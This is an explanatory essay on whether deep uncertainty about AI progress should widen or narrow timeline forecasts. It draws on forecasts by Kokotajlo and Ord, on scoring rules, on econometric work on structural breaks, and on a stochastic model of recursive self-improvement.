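# Whether deep uncertainty about the pace of AI progress should widen or narrow timeline forecasts

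## What a timeline forecast says and what its width means

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches some stated level of ability. The forecaster assigns a probability to each year in which this could happen, and usually a small probability to it never happening. Governments, companies and researchers use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. They may need to prepare quite differently if a forecast covers fifty years rather than three, even if the middle year is the same.

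Nobody knows how fast AI will progress over the next decade, and the people who study it disagree about which model of its progress is right. That is some reason to make a timeline forecast very wide, since the less one knows, the more dates one should allow for. But this reasoning doesn't distinguish between several kinds of ignorance, and a forecast can be too wide as well as too narrow. Deciding how wide it should be takes a few ideas from statistics, most of which are easiest to explain using a real forecast.

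### Reading a real forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 about the near future of AI. Early in 2026 he published a probability distribution for the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, argues that experts' lasting disagreement should push everyone towards broad forecasts. The philosopher Toby Ord uses Kokotajlo's distribution as his main example in the essay.

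The milestone is the event that the forecast dates, in this case the arrival of AI at that level. The choice of milestone can change the forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen things that people mean by "timelines", from the creation of a system with certain abilities to the point at which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a person could sensibly hold a different distribution for each.

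The mode of Kokotajlo's distribution, the single most likely year, was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His median, or 50th percentile, was 2030, meaning that he gave a 50% chance of arrival by that date. His 10th percentile, the date by which he gave a 10% chance of arrival, fell in 2027, and his 90th fell sometime after 2050. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles is the 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the milestone comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later.

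The distribution is heavily right-skewed, with the early end of the interval about three years before the median and the late end more than twenty years after it. Nearly every timeline forecast is skewed this way, because the event cannot happen before today but can take almost any length of time. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to everything later, so a planner who acted only on the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

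We can measure the width of this interval in two ways. Absolute width is the number of years it spans. On Ord's rounding, Kokotajlo's interval runs from 1 to 25 years ahead, so its absolute width is about 24 years. Relative width is the ratio of the longest plausible wait to the shortest, here 25 to 1. The choice of measure can change which forecasts look more confident. Ord's own forecast, for a somewhat different milestone, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. That interval is about four times as wide as Kokotajlo's in years, but the ratios are close, at 33 to 1 and 25 to 1. Much of the apparent difference in confidence comes from how far away each man puts the median.

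No single number adequately summarizes a forecast with this shape, and readers who want one tend to use whichever is available. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had pushed back their date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as people). AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the journalists had compared the mode of the old forecast, 2027, with a different statistic from the new one. Kokotajlo's median had also moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, but by less than the headlines implied.

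The other statistic in that comparison was the date that the group's model gives when every input is set to its median, which is not necessarily the model's median date. Suppose that AI has to pass through two stages in sequence, each with a constant monthly chance of ending and a median length of 2 years. Adding the medians gives 4 years, but the median of the total is about 4.8 years, because a stage can run far more than 2 years over its median but can finish at most 2 years under it.

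Kokotajlo's early-2026 numbers are now out of date. By April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median had moved about a year and a half earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave chances of between 35% and 65% that the same milestone would arrive before 2028, compared with somewhere between 10% and 27% in the early-2026 distribution. The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, because the November ones assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, whereas the group had earlier left it unclear whether its forecasts allowed for a slowdown. Such a condition is as much a part of the forecast as the milestone is, and ruling out slowdowns narrows the forecast by removing some of the late dates.

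### Two things "widen" can mean

A forecaster who says she is less sure than before and has widened her forecast may mean that she kept the median where it was and stretched both tails, which makes both very early and very late arrival more likely. Or she may mean that she moved the median later, and the tail with it, which makes arrival in the next few years less likely.

A lognormal distribution illustrates the difference. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time itself has a right skew. The median wait, $m$, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, $\sigma$, determine the distribution, and $\sigma$ controls its relative width. The 80% interval runs from $m e^{-1.28\sigma}$ to $m e^{1.28\sigma}$, so its ends are the median divided and multiplied by the same factor. Kokotajlo's forecast roughly fits this pattern. His median was about 5 years off, and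 his interval ran from about a fifth of that to about five times that, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 1.25.

Take a forecaster with a median wait of 8 years and a $\sigma$ of 0.8, and give her a reason to feel less sure.

| | Starting forecast | Stretched around the median | Median moved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 8 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Log standard deviation | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
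| 80% interval | 2.9 to 22 years | 1.7 to 37 years | 4.3 to 33 years |
| Most likely wait (mode) | 4.2 years | 1.9 years | 6.3 years |
| Chance of arrival within 2 years | 4% | 12% | 1% |
| Chance of a wait over 25 years | 8% | 17% | 18% |

Stretching the forecast triples the chance of arrival within 2 years. The mode also moves earlier, from just over 4 years to just under 2, even though the forecaster has no new evidence for early arrival. Moving the median to 12 years instead gives almost the same chance of a very long wait, but cuts the chance of arrival within 2 years to about 1%. Two people could therefore both say they widened their forecasts because they had become more uncertain, and agree about the far future, but give chances of arrival within 2 years that differ tenfold.

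When a forecaster becomes more uncertain but keeps the same median, early arrival can become more likely. It is therefore a mistake, at least in that case, to take "uncertain" to mean "probably not soon."

Forecasters widen their forecasts and shift their medians, sometimes at the same time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each used judgement to adjust the output of a shared model. The model forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would value so highly for coding that it would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. It gave a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Those cuts alone could come from either widening the forecast or shifting it later, since stretching a forecast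 around a fixed median also lowers the odds of arrival by any date after the median. But he also wrote that unknown unknowns "should shift the median later". Unknown obstacles would delay the milestone and unknown shortcuts would hasten it, so a forecaster who moves the median needs a reason to think that one outweighs the other.

A commenter on Ord's Effective Altruism Forum essay wrote that giving weight to other people's opinions made their own distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raised the probability they gave to very short timelines.

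### Where the width comes from

A forecaster may lack several quite different kinds of knowledge, and each enters the forecast by its own door.

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the values of the numbers inside a model whose form one takes as given. The August update contains a clean case. Its authors define coding uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and suppose that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is $U_0$ today and has to reach $U_1$ for an Automated Coder, and the doubling time is $d$, then the wait is

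$$d \times \log_2 \frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the target and 5 months for the doubling time. That makes 4.2 doublings and a wait of about 21 months. But staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic suggested a faster pace, about 3.5 months per doubling after a correction for one unusually strong model. Changing only that input shortens the wait to 15 months. Lifland et al. record that Kokotajlo chose the longer doubling time partly out of deference to colleagues.

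Structural uncertainty means not knowing which form of model is right. In timeline forecasting, the standard example is the growth of time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, with a steady doubling time, but forecasters disagree about whether growth will be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Lifland and colleagues say this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions", which is one reason they now put more weight on coding uplift, where the shape of the curve matters less. Measuring the current doubling time more carefully would not settle whether growth will be superexponential.

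Some of the width comes from irreducible randomness and would remain even if a forecaster had the right model and the right numbers. For example, AI progress depends on chips, and most of the West's advanced chips come from Taiwan. Ord mentions a Chinese invasion of the island among the things that might happen before 2035, and even the best model of AI progress could not predict the date of a war. He attributes part of the difference between today's world and one in which AI arrives late to "random diffusion and chaos". The further off the milestone is, the more time there is for such events.

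Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. The August update also contains an example, though it does not use the term. It uses three methods to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, and each forecaster chose his own weights for combining them. These weights are judgements, because there are no past Automated Coders to test the methods against, as a weather service can test its models against thousands of past days. Reasonable people can therefore choose different weights from the same evidence. Some theorists conclude that forecasters in this position should state a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

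Forecasters who do want one distribution usually build a mixture: they average the probabilities of several models, or several people, with weights. A basic result called the law of total variance says how wide a mixture is. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is a measure of spread. The variance of a mixture equals the average variance within its components plus the variance between their means. Writing $T$ for the waiting time and $M$ for the model that turns out to be right,

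$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid M)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[T \mid M]).$$

Suppose one model gives a mean wait of 4 years and another gives 16, each with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the forecaster weights them equally. The average variance within the models is 9, and the variance between their means is 36. The total is 45, which gives a standard deviation of 6.7 years, more than twice that of either model alone. Most of the variance comes from not knowing which model to believe, and a forecaster who reported only the spread within her favourite model would leave that part out.

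The formula requires a mean and a variance, and a forecast that gives any probability to "never" has neither. This is a good practical reason to describe timeline forecasts by percentiles. The lesson about the two sources of spread still holds, and one can also apply the formula to the logarithm of the wait, using only the scenarios in which the milestone arrives.

The term for differences between models can also be close to zero. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because his three methods gave nearly the same date. That is a sensible reading of the formula, but the three methods all set one input of the same larger model, so their agreement did not test the rest of it. Less than three months later, the November update used a report by the evaluation group METR to estimate that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge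 that even the most aggressive of the group's August distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. This could be chance, but it looks more like an error that all the methods share, which averaging them cannot remove.

### How to tell whether a forecast is too wide or too narrow

Statisticians judge probabilistic forecasts by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster issues many 80% intervals, about 80% of them should contain the true date. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (Pal, 2009) quotes Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, who define calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone.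 They aim to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A timeline forecast that is wider than it needs to be has the same fault. The opposite fault is false precision, where a forecast is narrow without the knowledge to justify it.

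A scoring rule puts both failings on one scale. The logarithmic score, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses, is the main example. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as

$$S = -\log p(y),$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $p(y)$ is the probability density that the forecaster had placed there. Low scores are good. The total probability is fixed at 100%, so a forecaster who raises the density at some dates has to lower it at others, and she pays for that if one of those others turns out to be the date. The rule is also strictly proper: a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes, and any other report does worse. She gains nothing by padding her forecast to look humble or trimming it to look expert.

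Here are the scores, with natural logarithms, for three lognormal forecasts that share a median wait of 8 years.

| Log standard deviation | 80% interval | Arrival after 2 years | Arrival after 8 years | Arrival after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.4 to 12 years | 11.1 | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 to 22 years | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 to 37 years | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The narrow forecast does modestly better than the others if the milestone arrives at its median, but terribly if it arrives at 2 or 25 years. The widest forecast never does terribly, but it consistently does worse than narrower ones when the milestone arrives near the middle of the range.

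One can work out the average price of getting the width wrong. If the true log standard deviation is $s$ and the forecaster uses $\sigma$, with the median correct, her expected score is worse than the best possible by

$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{s} + \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Doubling the proper width worsens the score by 0.32, while halving it worsens the score by 0.81. Under this score, a forecaster who gets the width wrong by a factor of two therefore does better by being too wide than too narrow.

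Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved a related result for yes-or-no events. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the logarithmic score gives the more uncertain one a better expected score. If an event has an 80% chance, for instance, a forecast of 70% does better on average than a forecast of 90%. But Machete also found that the Brier score, which uses squared errors, rates the two forecasts equally, and that another respectable rule, the spherical score, rates the overconfident one higher. So the case for widening a forecast when in doubt depends partly on how much worse one thinks a nasty surprise is than a vague answer.

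Timeline forecasts are also hard to test for calibration under any scoring rule, because calibration can only be measured over many forecasts and each milestone arrives once. If AI matches top human experts in 2029, that will be one data point about Kokotajlo's distribution, and it will be consistent with many other distributions too. Forecasters can gather more evidence by scoring predictions about smaller, nearer events, provided that skill at those carries over to timelines.

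A forecast's width should shrink on average as evidence comes in. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) states that, among calibrated forecasts, one that uses more information is on average at least as sharp as one that uses less. New evidence can still widen a particular forecast. In the earlier example of two models with mean waits of 4 and 16 years, a forecaster who is 95% sure of the short one has a standard deviation of about 4 years. If she then discovers a flaw in the evidence that had persuaded her, and her weights fall back to even, her standard deviation rises to 6.7 years. Her forecast should be wider even though she knows more than she did before.

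## Does faster change make forecasts less reliable?

A common argument for wide timeline forecasts starts from the speed of AI progress. It goes roughly like this:

1. Forecasts rest on regularities in past data.
2. Rapid change breaks those regularities.
3. Broken regularities make forecast errors larger.
4. So when change is rapid, forecasts should be wider.

Forecasts rest on past regularities. People who extend a trend line rely on one, and so do people who go by intuition, because their intuitions about technology come from past experience. "Rapid change" can mean that progress is fast or that the rate of progress has itself changed, and forecasts are much more reliable when progress is fast but steady than when its rate changes.

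### Fast trends can be regular

If a measure of AI ability kept doubling every four months, it would be easy to forecast. Faster growth makes forecasts less reliable only if it also makes the trend noisier or the growth rate more likely to change.

A trend might slow because fast growth uses something up. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarizes a podcast interview in which Ord gives an example. Some of the early growth in the computing power behind AI came from companies spending more money and moving existing chip capacity over to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. Faster growth exhausts such sources sooner. Suppose AI starts with 1% of the world's chip production and its share keeps doubling. It can double about six times before it runs out of chip production to take. That takes about six years if the share doubles every year, and about three if it doubles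 every six months. Either way, AI has gained the same amount of chip capacity by the time the trend slows. With faster doubling, the slowdown comes earlier, and so does every milestone before it.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) compares how the costs of different technologies fell over time. For each technology, it estimates the average yearly improvement, measured as the fall in the logarithm of cost, and the typical size of random deviations from that average. Technologies that improved faster tended to have larger deviations. The typical deviation is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate, a line that accounts for 87% of the variation across technologies. The paper suggests that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

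Faster-improving technologies are noisier, which supports the argument, but they aren't noisier relative to how much they improve. On the fitted line, a technology that improves at a rate of 0.1 a year (a cost reduction of about 10%) has a typical deviation of 0.096, almost as large as the improvement. One that improves four times as fast has a typical deviation of 0.324, about four-fifths of its improvement. These are comparisons between different technologies, so a single technology that speeds up might behave differently.

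### What a break does to a forecast

Econometricians have studied how past patterns break down for decades, because the economies they forecast keep changing. Clements and Hendry summarize their theory of these breakdowns in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008). They define forecast failure as forecasts being significantly less accurate than expected from the model's fit to past data. They attribute most such failures to location shifts, which are changes in the average level of a variable.

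Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, explain why with some simple algebra. With only one explanatory variable, their model is

$$y_t = \theta + \beta(z_{t-1} - \kappa) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y$ is the quantity to forecast, $z$ is something that helps to predict it, $\kappa$ is the average of $z$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The term in brackets averages zero, so $\theta$ is the average of $y$.

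If $\beta$ changes after a forecaster has estimated the model, she gives $z$ the wrong weight and her errors grow, but they still average zero. If $\theta$ changes to $\theta^*$ instead, her errors average $\theta^* - \theta$ until she revises her estimate of $\theta$. A model that leaves out a relevant variable need not fail if nothing shifts. It fits the past less well, so the forecaster already knows to expect larger errors.

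Clements and Hendry simulated an economy with two variables. They changed all its intercepts and feedback parameters by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the noise but held the long-run averages fixed, and the resulting series looked almost identical to the original. When they moved the long-run averages by just three standard deviations, the series changed drastically.

Their real example is the UK money supply. In 1984 British banks began to pay interest on some current accounts, so people had a new reason to keep money in them. One model of the money supply had held steady for almost a decade, but it did not include this interest rate. It forecast falls in the inflation-adjusted money supply during the fastest rise on record, and almost all the outcomes from 1985 to 1989 were outside the 95% intervals of its forecasts for the next quarter.

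Wider intervals would have contained more of the outcomes, but the forecasts would still have been too low quarter after quarter. Clements and Hendry contrast a location shift with a fat-tailed distribution, which gives extreme outcomes more probability than a bell curve does. After a shift, the next outcome will probably be near the new average, but a fat-tailed distribution around the old average puts as much probability on the wrong side as on the right one. After a break, the forecaster therefore needs above all to move her forecast toward the new average.

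She can do this by giving more weight to the latest data, for instance by adding her most recent error to her next forecast. Castle and her co-authors tested this on the recession that began in 2008. From early 2008 to mid-2011, a simple model overestimated annual UK growth by 1.1 percentage points on average, with a typical error of 1.6 points. The correction cut the average overestimate to 0.1 points and the typical error to 1.0. But for unemployment between 2009 and 2014, the same kind of correction raised a model's typical error from 0.9 points to 1.1. Unemployment had kept to its long-run relationship with interest rates and growth, so the correction only added noise. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same trade-off for a related method, which removes the parts of a model that are prone to shifts but increases the variance of its errors.

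These results apply fairly well to AI timelines. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and each doubling takes five months. A one-off leap worth two doublings brings the milestone 10 months closer. Shortening the doubling time to four months also brings it 10 months closer, but would bring it 20 months closer if it were twenty doublings away. A forecaster who keeps using the old doubling time will predict dates that are too late, and widening her forecast around the old median won't correct this. Switching to recent data removes the bias but leaves her with less data. If each year's deviation is independent of the others, a growth rate estimated from two years of data has twice the standard error of one estimated from eight.

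This is a sound reason to widen a forecast, but it comes from a change in the growth rate and would apply equally if progress had slowed. Forecasters also have a reason to widen their intervals before any shift occurs. Clements and Hendry point out that standard intervals allow only for errors in estimating the model and for ordinary future shocks, so they understate the range of outcomes wherever unexpected shifts occur. How much to add depends on how often such shifts come and how large they are, and knowing the speed of progress isn't enough to determine either.

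### An experiment with growth that stops

Forecasters can also go wrong when fast growth stops. Merrill, Lee and Karger tested language models on this in *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), using 50 artificial epidemics generated from a standard model of infectious disease. New infections grew exponentially until a public health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%, after which cases peaked and declined. The language models were given the first 60 days as a list of unlabelled numbers and had to forecast up to 210 days ahead. The measure always came after day 60, so the numbers contained no sign of it.

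Each model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and penalizes probability more heavily the further it is from that outcome. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general capability and forecasting accuracy was -0.62, so the more capable models tended to forecast worse. When the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61 and the more capable models tended to forecast better, so a sudden break alone was not enough to make them forecast worse.

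More capable models identified the exponential trend and extrapolated it further, which raised the upper tails of their forecasts but not the lower tails. When the growth trend broke, the upper tails were far above the outcome. The researchers measured this in more detail in a strategy game and in historical measles data. There, the more capable models gave wider forecasts, and their 90th percentiles were better calibrated. They still scored worse, because in the many cases where growth died out, their upper tails were too high by a huge margin. Widening a forecast can therefore make it worse if it extends the wrong tail.

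Merrill and colleagues found similar results for COVID-19 (-0.54), US house prices (-0.67) and hyperinflation (-0.59), but they had picked those cases because their growth trends were known to have broken. The measles data are better evidence because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962. In those data, the more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (-0.41). Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

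Telling the models that the trend might not continue made no difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, though it helped somewhat with house prices. In one case, when forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but gave that possibility hardly any weight. It continued, "But following the trend...", and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

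The experiment is a limited guide to AI timelines because growth slowed and reversed in all the artificial epidemics. A forecaster who extrapolated was therefore bound to overshoot. If growth had sped up in some of the series instead, high upper tails would have improved the forecasts. Nobody knows how often AI trends will speed up or slow down.

The models were also forecasting the size of a quantity on a given date, whereas a timeline forecast gives the date on which a quantity reaches a given size. Suppose ability doubles every five months and a forecaster overestimates its level tenfold. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, so her date is off by about 17 months. If ability doubled every two and a half months, the same error would put her date off by only about 8 months. Faster growth therefore makes errors in dates smaller, even though it makes errors in levels look huge. This doesn't hold if growth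 stops for good before the milestone, because the milestone is then never reached.

### Speed also shortens the wait

The main objection to the argument from rapid change is that faster progress can narrow the range of forecast dates. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and each doubling will take between 3 and 8 months. The wait is then between 30 and 80 months, a range of 50 months. If progress goes twice as fast, each doubling takes between 1.5 and 4 months, and the wait is between 15 and 40 months, a range of 25 months.

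| | Months per doubling | Wait for ten doublings | Absolute width | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 3 to 8 | 30 to 80 months | 50 months | 2.7 to 1 |
| Twice the speed | 1.5 to 4 | 15 to 40 months | 25 months | 2.7 to 1 |
| Twice the speed, less certain | 1 to 6 | 10 to 60 months | 50 months | 6 to 1 |

Doubling the speed of progress halves the forecast's width in months but leaves its relative width unchanged. The forecast would stay as wide in months only if the forecaster became much less sure of the speed, as in the bottom row, where the longest plausible doubling time is six times the shortest. That could happen if, for example, progress had only just sped up and nobody knew whether it would last. But fast progress alone is not a reason to be less sure of the speed.

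The number of doublings may be uncertain too. Ord points out that even if METR's trend in time horizons continues perfectly, nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AGI. If the milestone could be anywhere from 5 to 20 doublings away, the wait could be anywhere from 15 to 160 months at the original speed, or from 7.5 to 80 months at twice that speed. This added uncertainty makes the forecast far wider, but progress at twice the speed still halves the range in months.

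This arithmetic treats the doubling time as unknown but steady. If progress also deviates randomly from year to year, speed does raise the relative width somewhat. We can calculate how long a cost takes to fall a hundredfold using the line fitted in *How predictable is technological progress?* and assuming that each year's deviation is independent. For a technology that improves at a rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait is 46 years with a standard deviation of 6.5 years, or 14% of the wait. For one that improves four times as fast, the average wait is 11.5 years with a standard deviation of 2.7 years, or 24%. The faster technology takes fewer years, so its good and bad years have less time to cancel out.

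The argument therefore has some merit if "wider" means wider relative to the median, although the forecast still becomes narrower in years. Width in years matters to someone deciding whether to begin a five-year project, while relative width matters to someone who wants to know how many times longer than the median the wait could be.

### When progress feeds on itself

This section has so far treated the pace of AI progress as set by outside factors. But AI may also speed up its own development, which would make the growth rate itself change. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an accelerating curve of this general kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but actual population has fallen far below it.

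Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, mention this episode in a mathematical study from October that asks how uncertain such a date should be. They start from a feedback law used in the economics of research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda - \beta.$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software and $c$ sets the pace. AI does all the research, so better software means more research effort. The number $\lambda$ measures how much extra progress that effort brings, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the two are equal, $\varepsilon$ is zero and growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is larger, growth is superexponential, and infinitely many doublings take a finite amount of time. In the model, this is called an explosion. No real system can become infinitely good, so the model must have stopped applying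 by the explosion date.

In the researchers' example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.39 and the initial doubling time is roughly 4.5 months. The law then gives a single explosion date, 16.65 months away.

Next they make progress random. Software improves in separate steps, each of which multiplies $A$ by the same factor. The wait for each step is random but tends to be shorter than the last. If each step doubles $A$, the average wait shrinks by 24% each time, and adding up the waits gives a distribution of explosion dates with a mean of 19 months and a 90% interval from 9.7 to 31.9 months. The width of the interval depends heavily on the size of the steps. With steps of 1% the interval is only 15.5 to 17.9 months, because hundreds of small waits average out. With tenfold steps it runs from 6.9 to 57 months.

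The forecast sharpens in absolute terms as the explosion gets nearer, but Li and colleagues prove that the relative uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks, even when the observer knows all the parameters. After each step, the process that remains is an exact copy of the original running faster, so the remaining time has the same distribution on a compressed scale. With steps that double $A$, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its mean. When the mean is 19 months, the standard deviation is 7 months, and when the mean is 1.9 months, it is about three weeks. Later waits are too short to average out the randomness of the next few.

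As in the ten-doublings example, the absolute width falls as progress speeds up, while the relative width stays the same. A plan to respond should therefore depend more on the current doubling time than on a date. Suppose a government needs 12 months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. With doubling-sized steps, it has to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In the illustration, that wait begins at 4.5 months, so the government is already too late to have a 95% chance.

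The model assumes that improvements are independent of one another and never go backwards, that the exponent $\varepsilon$ stays constant, and that shortages of computing power or data never slow progress. What counts as one improvement is a modelling choice with no direct counterpart in real data. When the researchers added a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it, however short, growth could still be extremely fast, but $A$ no longer became infinite in finite time. They describe their numbers as illustrations of the theorems and do not forecast AI development.

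### Not knowing whether progress will accelerate

The 37% figure assumes that the observer knows $\varepsilon$, which nobody does. Li and colleagues cite one estimate of the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. An explosion happens if the ratio is above 1, though it can take extremely long to arrive if the ratio is only just above 1. Below 1, extra research effort doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and there is no explosion.

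The feedback law makes this precise. If $g$ is the current growth rate, the explosion comes after

$$T = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g}.$$

The wait exceeds some long time $t$ only if $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and $1/(gt)$, a range that halves whenever $t$ doubles. If the forecaster gives some probability to values of $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily close to zero, the chance of waiting longer than $t$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is a very slow decline. The random waits between improvements don't produce this slow decline, because the probability of a long one falls exponentially with its length.

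With a distribution that matches the cited interval, the chance of an explosion ever happening is 74%. If it does happen, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than 5 years and a 7% chance of more than 10. The mean wait is infinite, because waits of 10 to 20 years add about 6 months to the mean, waits of 20 to 40 years add about 6 more, and so on for each further doubling. A forecaster could therefore be certain that an explosion will come, think it more likely than not within 18 months, and still have no finite average date.

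Here uncertainty about acceleration widens the forecast in both absolute and relative terms, mostly at the late end. As usual, doubling the current speed $g$ while keeping the same beliefs about $\varepsilon$ halves every percentile of $T$. It also roughly halves the chance of waiting past any distant date.

Could an observer narrow the forecast by watching whether progress accelerates? Li and colleagues worked out how many improvements she would need to see. They gave her every advantage. She sees each improvement as it arrives, knows the rate at the start, and has only two possibilities to tell apart, a constant rate or one that rises by a known proportion after each improvement. She decides once, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. For small improvements, the number she needs is close to

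$$n = \frac{3.19}{\ell^{2/3}}, \qquad \ell = \varepsilon \ln(1+h),$$

where $h$ is the size of each improvement, so that $h = 0.01$ means 1%. At first the two possibilities look almost the same. After $k$ improvements the logarithms of the two rates differ by $k\ell$, and the information in each wait grows with the square of that difference, so the total grows roughly as $\ell^2 n^3$. The later improvements therefore provide most of the evidence. The exact figures are as follows.

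| Effect of each improvement on $A$ | Improvements needed | Average time until she can decide | Average time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Raises it by 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If AI progress comes in many small improvements, forecasters can detect acceleration while most of the wait for the forecast event still remains. Detecting it takes fewer observations if progress comes in a few large improvements, but by then the wait is almost over.

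A real observer would have a harder time in some ways, because she would see papers and product releases instead of individual improvements and wouldn't know the initial rate. The researchers suggest, but have not proved, that not knowing this rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. But she might have evidence that the model leaves out, such as direct measurements of how much AI helps researchers. Without such evidence, she may have to keep both steady and accelerating growth in her forecast for most of the wait.

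## Trend extrapolation when the shape of the curve is unknown

A forecaster who can't yet tell whether growth is steady or accelerating needs to know how much that doubt should widen her forecast. Some uncertainty would remain even if she knew the shape of the curve, so it helps to measure that uncertainty first.

### When the shape is known

Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?*, the study of technology costs described earlier, models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

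$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $y$ is the log cost, $\mu$ is the drift (the average yearly change) and $n$ is the shock, which has standard deviation $K$. Shocks are permanent, so after a bad year progress resumes from the new, higher cost and doesn't return to the old trend line.

To forecast the cost $\tau$ years ahead, a forecaster averages the last $m$ yearly changes to estimate the drift, then projects it forward. She can miss for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and because their variances add up, they contribute $K^2\tau$. Her estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of $K^2/m$. The forecast repeats that error every year, so after $\tau$ years the error is $\tau$ times as large and its variance is $\tau^2$ times as large. Adding the two parts gives

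$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The parts are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, the error in the drift is the larger part. With a record of five yearly changes, the standard deviation of the error is 1.1$K$ one year ahead, 3.2$K$ five years ahead and 10$K$ twenty years ahead. With 33 yearly changes, the twenty-year figure falls to 5.7$K$.

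Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. From a past date, they forecast a technology's cost using the previous six years of data, then compared the forecast with the actual cost. They made 6,391 such forecasts across 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so they cancelled out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by adding one parameter, fitted to the size of the errors, and the model then described the distribution of errors well too.

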